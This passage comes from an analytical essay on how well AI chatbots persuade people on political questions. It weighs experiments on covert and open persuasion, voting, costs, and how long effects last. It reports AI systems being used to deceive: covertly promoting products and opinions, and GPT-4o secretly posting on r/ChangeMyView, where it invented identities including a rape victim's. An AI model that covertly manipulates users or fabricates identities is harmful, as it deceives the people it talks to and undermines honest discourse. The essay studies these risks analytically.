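Fading over time also seems insufficient to explain why the open conversation had a larger effect than the covert one. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had people discuss college fees for undocumented immigrants with a chatbot. Five weeks later, 40% to 60% of the effect remained, depending on the measure. Even if the open conversation's effect had faded that much before anyone measured it, it would still have been at least four times as large as the covert effect.

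The evidence on openness is less direct. In the 2025 fees experiment, some participants were told that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was a person, and this made no detectable difference. But hiding that the persuader is an AI is different from hiding that it is trying to persuade. Covert promotion can work when someone is about to make a choice. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants picked a book from a large catalogue without knowing that the system was promoting some titles. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI can influence purchases.

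Attention, including whether the subject came up at all, is therefore the most likely main cause. This conclusion is reached by elimination, from studies that used different topics and models. A direct test would have a chatbot raise the same subject with everyone, with the same arguments and the same delay, and vary only whether it announced its aim.

### From survey answers to votes

A shift on a survey scale may not change what anyone does. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes an experiment in which a chat of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Someone whose support rises from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote the same way.

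Opinion and behaviour can also respond to different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI could get people to sign petitions and donate money. But its effects on attitudes and actions could be uncorrelated, and conversations packed with information, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at producing political action. A model's effect on opinions is therefore not a lower bound on its effect on behaviour.

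The donation experiment is valuable because it observed part of that path. People gave away real money, which they would not have to do if they were only giving a survey answer to please the researchers. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. The money was also a bonus people had just received, and few would object to the charity. The result shows that AI can change a small, immediate choice, but not how often it can change one that requires a bigger sacrifice.

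Voting is harder to study because the ballot is secret. Researchers can check official records of who voted, but not whom they voted for. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports a small effect on turnout from ordinary campaign texts.

### Getting people to take part

For a campaign that has to find its own audience, the number of votes changed is roughly

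people contacted × share who have a conversation × share of those who change their vote

Most persuasion experiments measure only something close to the last factor. Chen, Kalla and colleagues also estimated the share of people who have a conversation, by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If 5% of the people in those conversations changed their minds lastingly, as in the fees experiment, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. Even this estimate assumes that everyone who changes their mind about college fees also changes their vote.

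The same study put the cost of a persuaded voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites the comparison as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become, though he considers attention the real obstacle. The comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey is assumed to survive in real life. The researchers asked 12 experts to estimate this. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and applied no discount to the chatbot. With 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

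Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer models beat standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people, whereas the 2025 models had only matched them. This improvement increases the effect of each conversation but doesn't give people more reason to start one.

Recent campaigns had similar trouble getting replies. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that a group supporting Chris Taylor in the state's 2026 Supreme Court election sent texts from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 responded. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a response rate of 1.7% for another campaign, where 10 to 20% of those who replied continued the conversation for an hour or more. WNYC gives an industry figure of 5 to 10%, but it comes from people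 who sell such systems.

If 5% of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had switched from the other candidate, those 500 switches would have changed the margin by 1,000 votes. The 5% figure is generous, since a reply may be a single word. A change of 1,000 votes would still be enough to decide an occasional election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two earlier experiments, notes that political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and that shifts of that size can matter a great deal in close races.

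Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect. But it concerns advertisements made with AI rather than conversations with one, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point shift in either direction.

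### How long the effect has to last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the original conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. For a campaign that would otherwise have used human texters, the lasting uplift per conversation is the models' 1.5-point lead over people.

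Other studies have found more persistence over shorter periods. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that a chatbot reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine for at least a month. A campaign may not need longer than that, because it can hold its conversations shortly before people vote. Fading matters even less when the aim is a single action. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the donation participants a new £1 after about four and a half months, neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave, but the charity kept the money from the first round. Likewise, a fraud victim who has second thoughts a week later may be unable to get the money back.

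Repeated conversations might sustain an effect or add to it. The eight-week experiment shows that occasional covert arguments have little cumulative effect on average, but no participant had repeated open conversations.

### A chatbot that already has users

The low response rates apply to campaigns that have to attract people to a chatbot. A company that runs a popular one, or someone who secretly alters it, already has an audience. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users. If 0.9% of them accepted an invitation to an openly persuasive conversation and 21% of those changed their minds, that would be about 190,000 people. A covert shift of one percentage point across all users would change the minds of a million.

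The million is much less certain, since the covert effect may be zero. Both totals would be smaller if an operator pushed everyone in the same direction, because many users would already agree. A company that manipulated its users for eight weeks would also risk discovery. But the comparison shows that the method with by far the smaller effect per person could still have the larger effect on an election, so the eight-week result is more reassuring about campaigns than about whoever controls a widely used model.

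Experiments may also underestimate what a less scrupulous persuader could do. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their opinions. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's written arguments, it ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly let it post on the forum, it reached about the 98th. Contractor ratings and success with real users are different measures, so the gap may not reflect a difference in skill. But on the forum the model also invented identities, including a rape victim's. Ethics rules normally keep researchers from testing such lies, but they would not stop a fraudster or a hostile government from using them.
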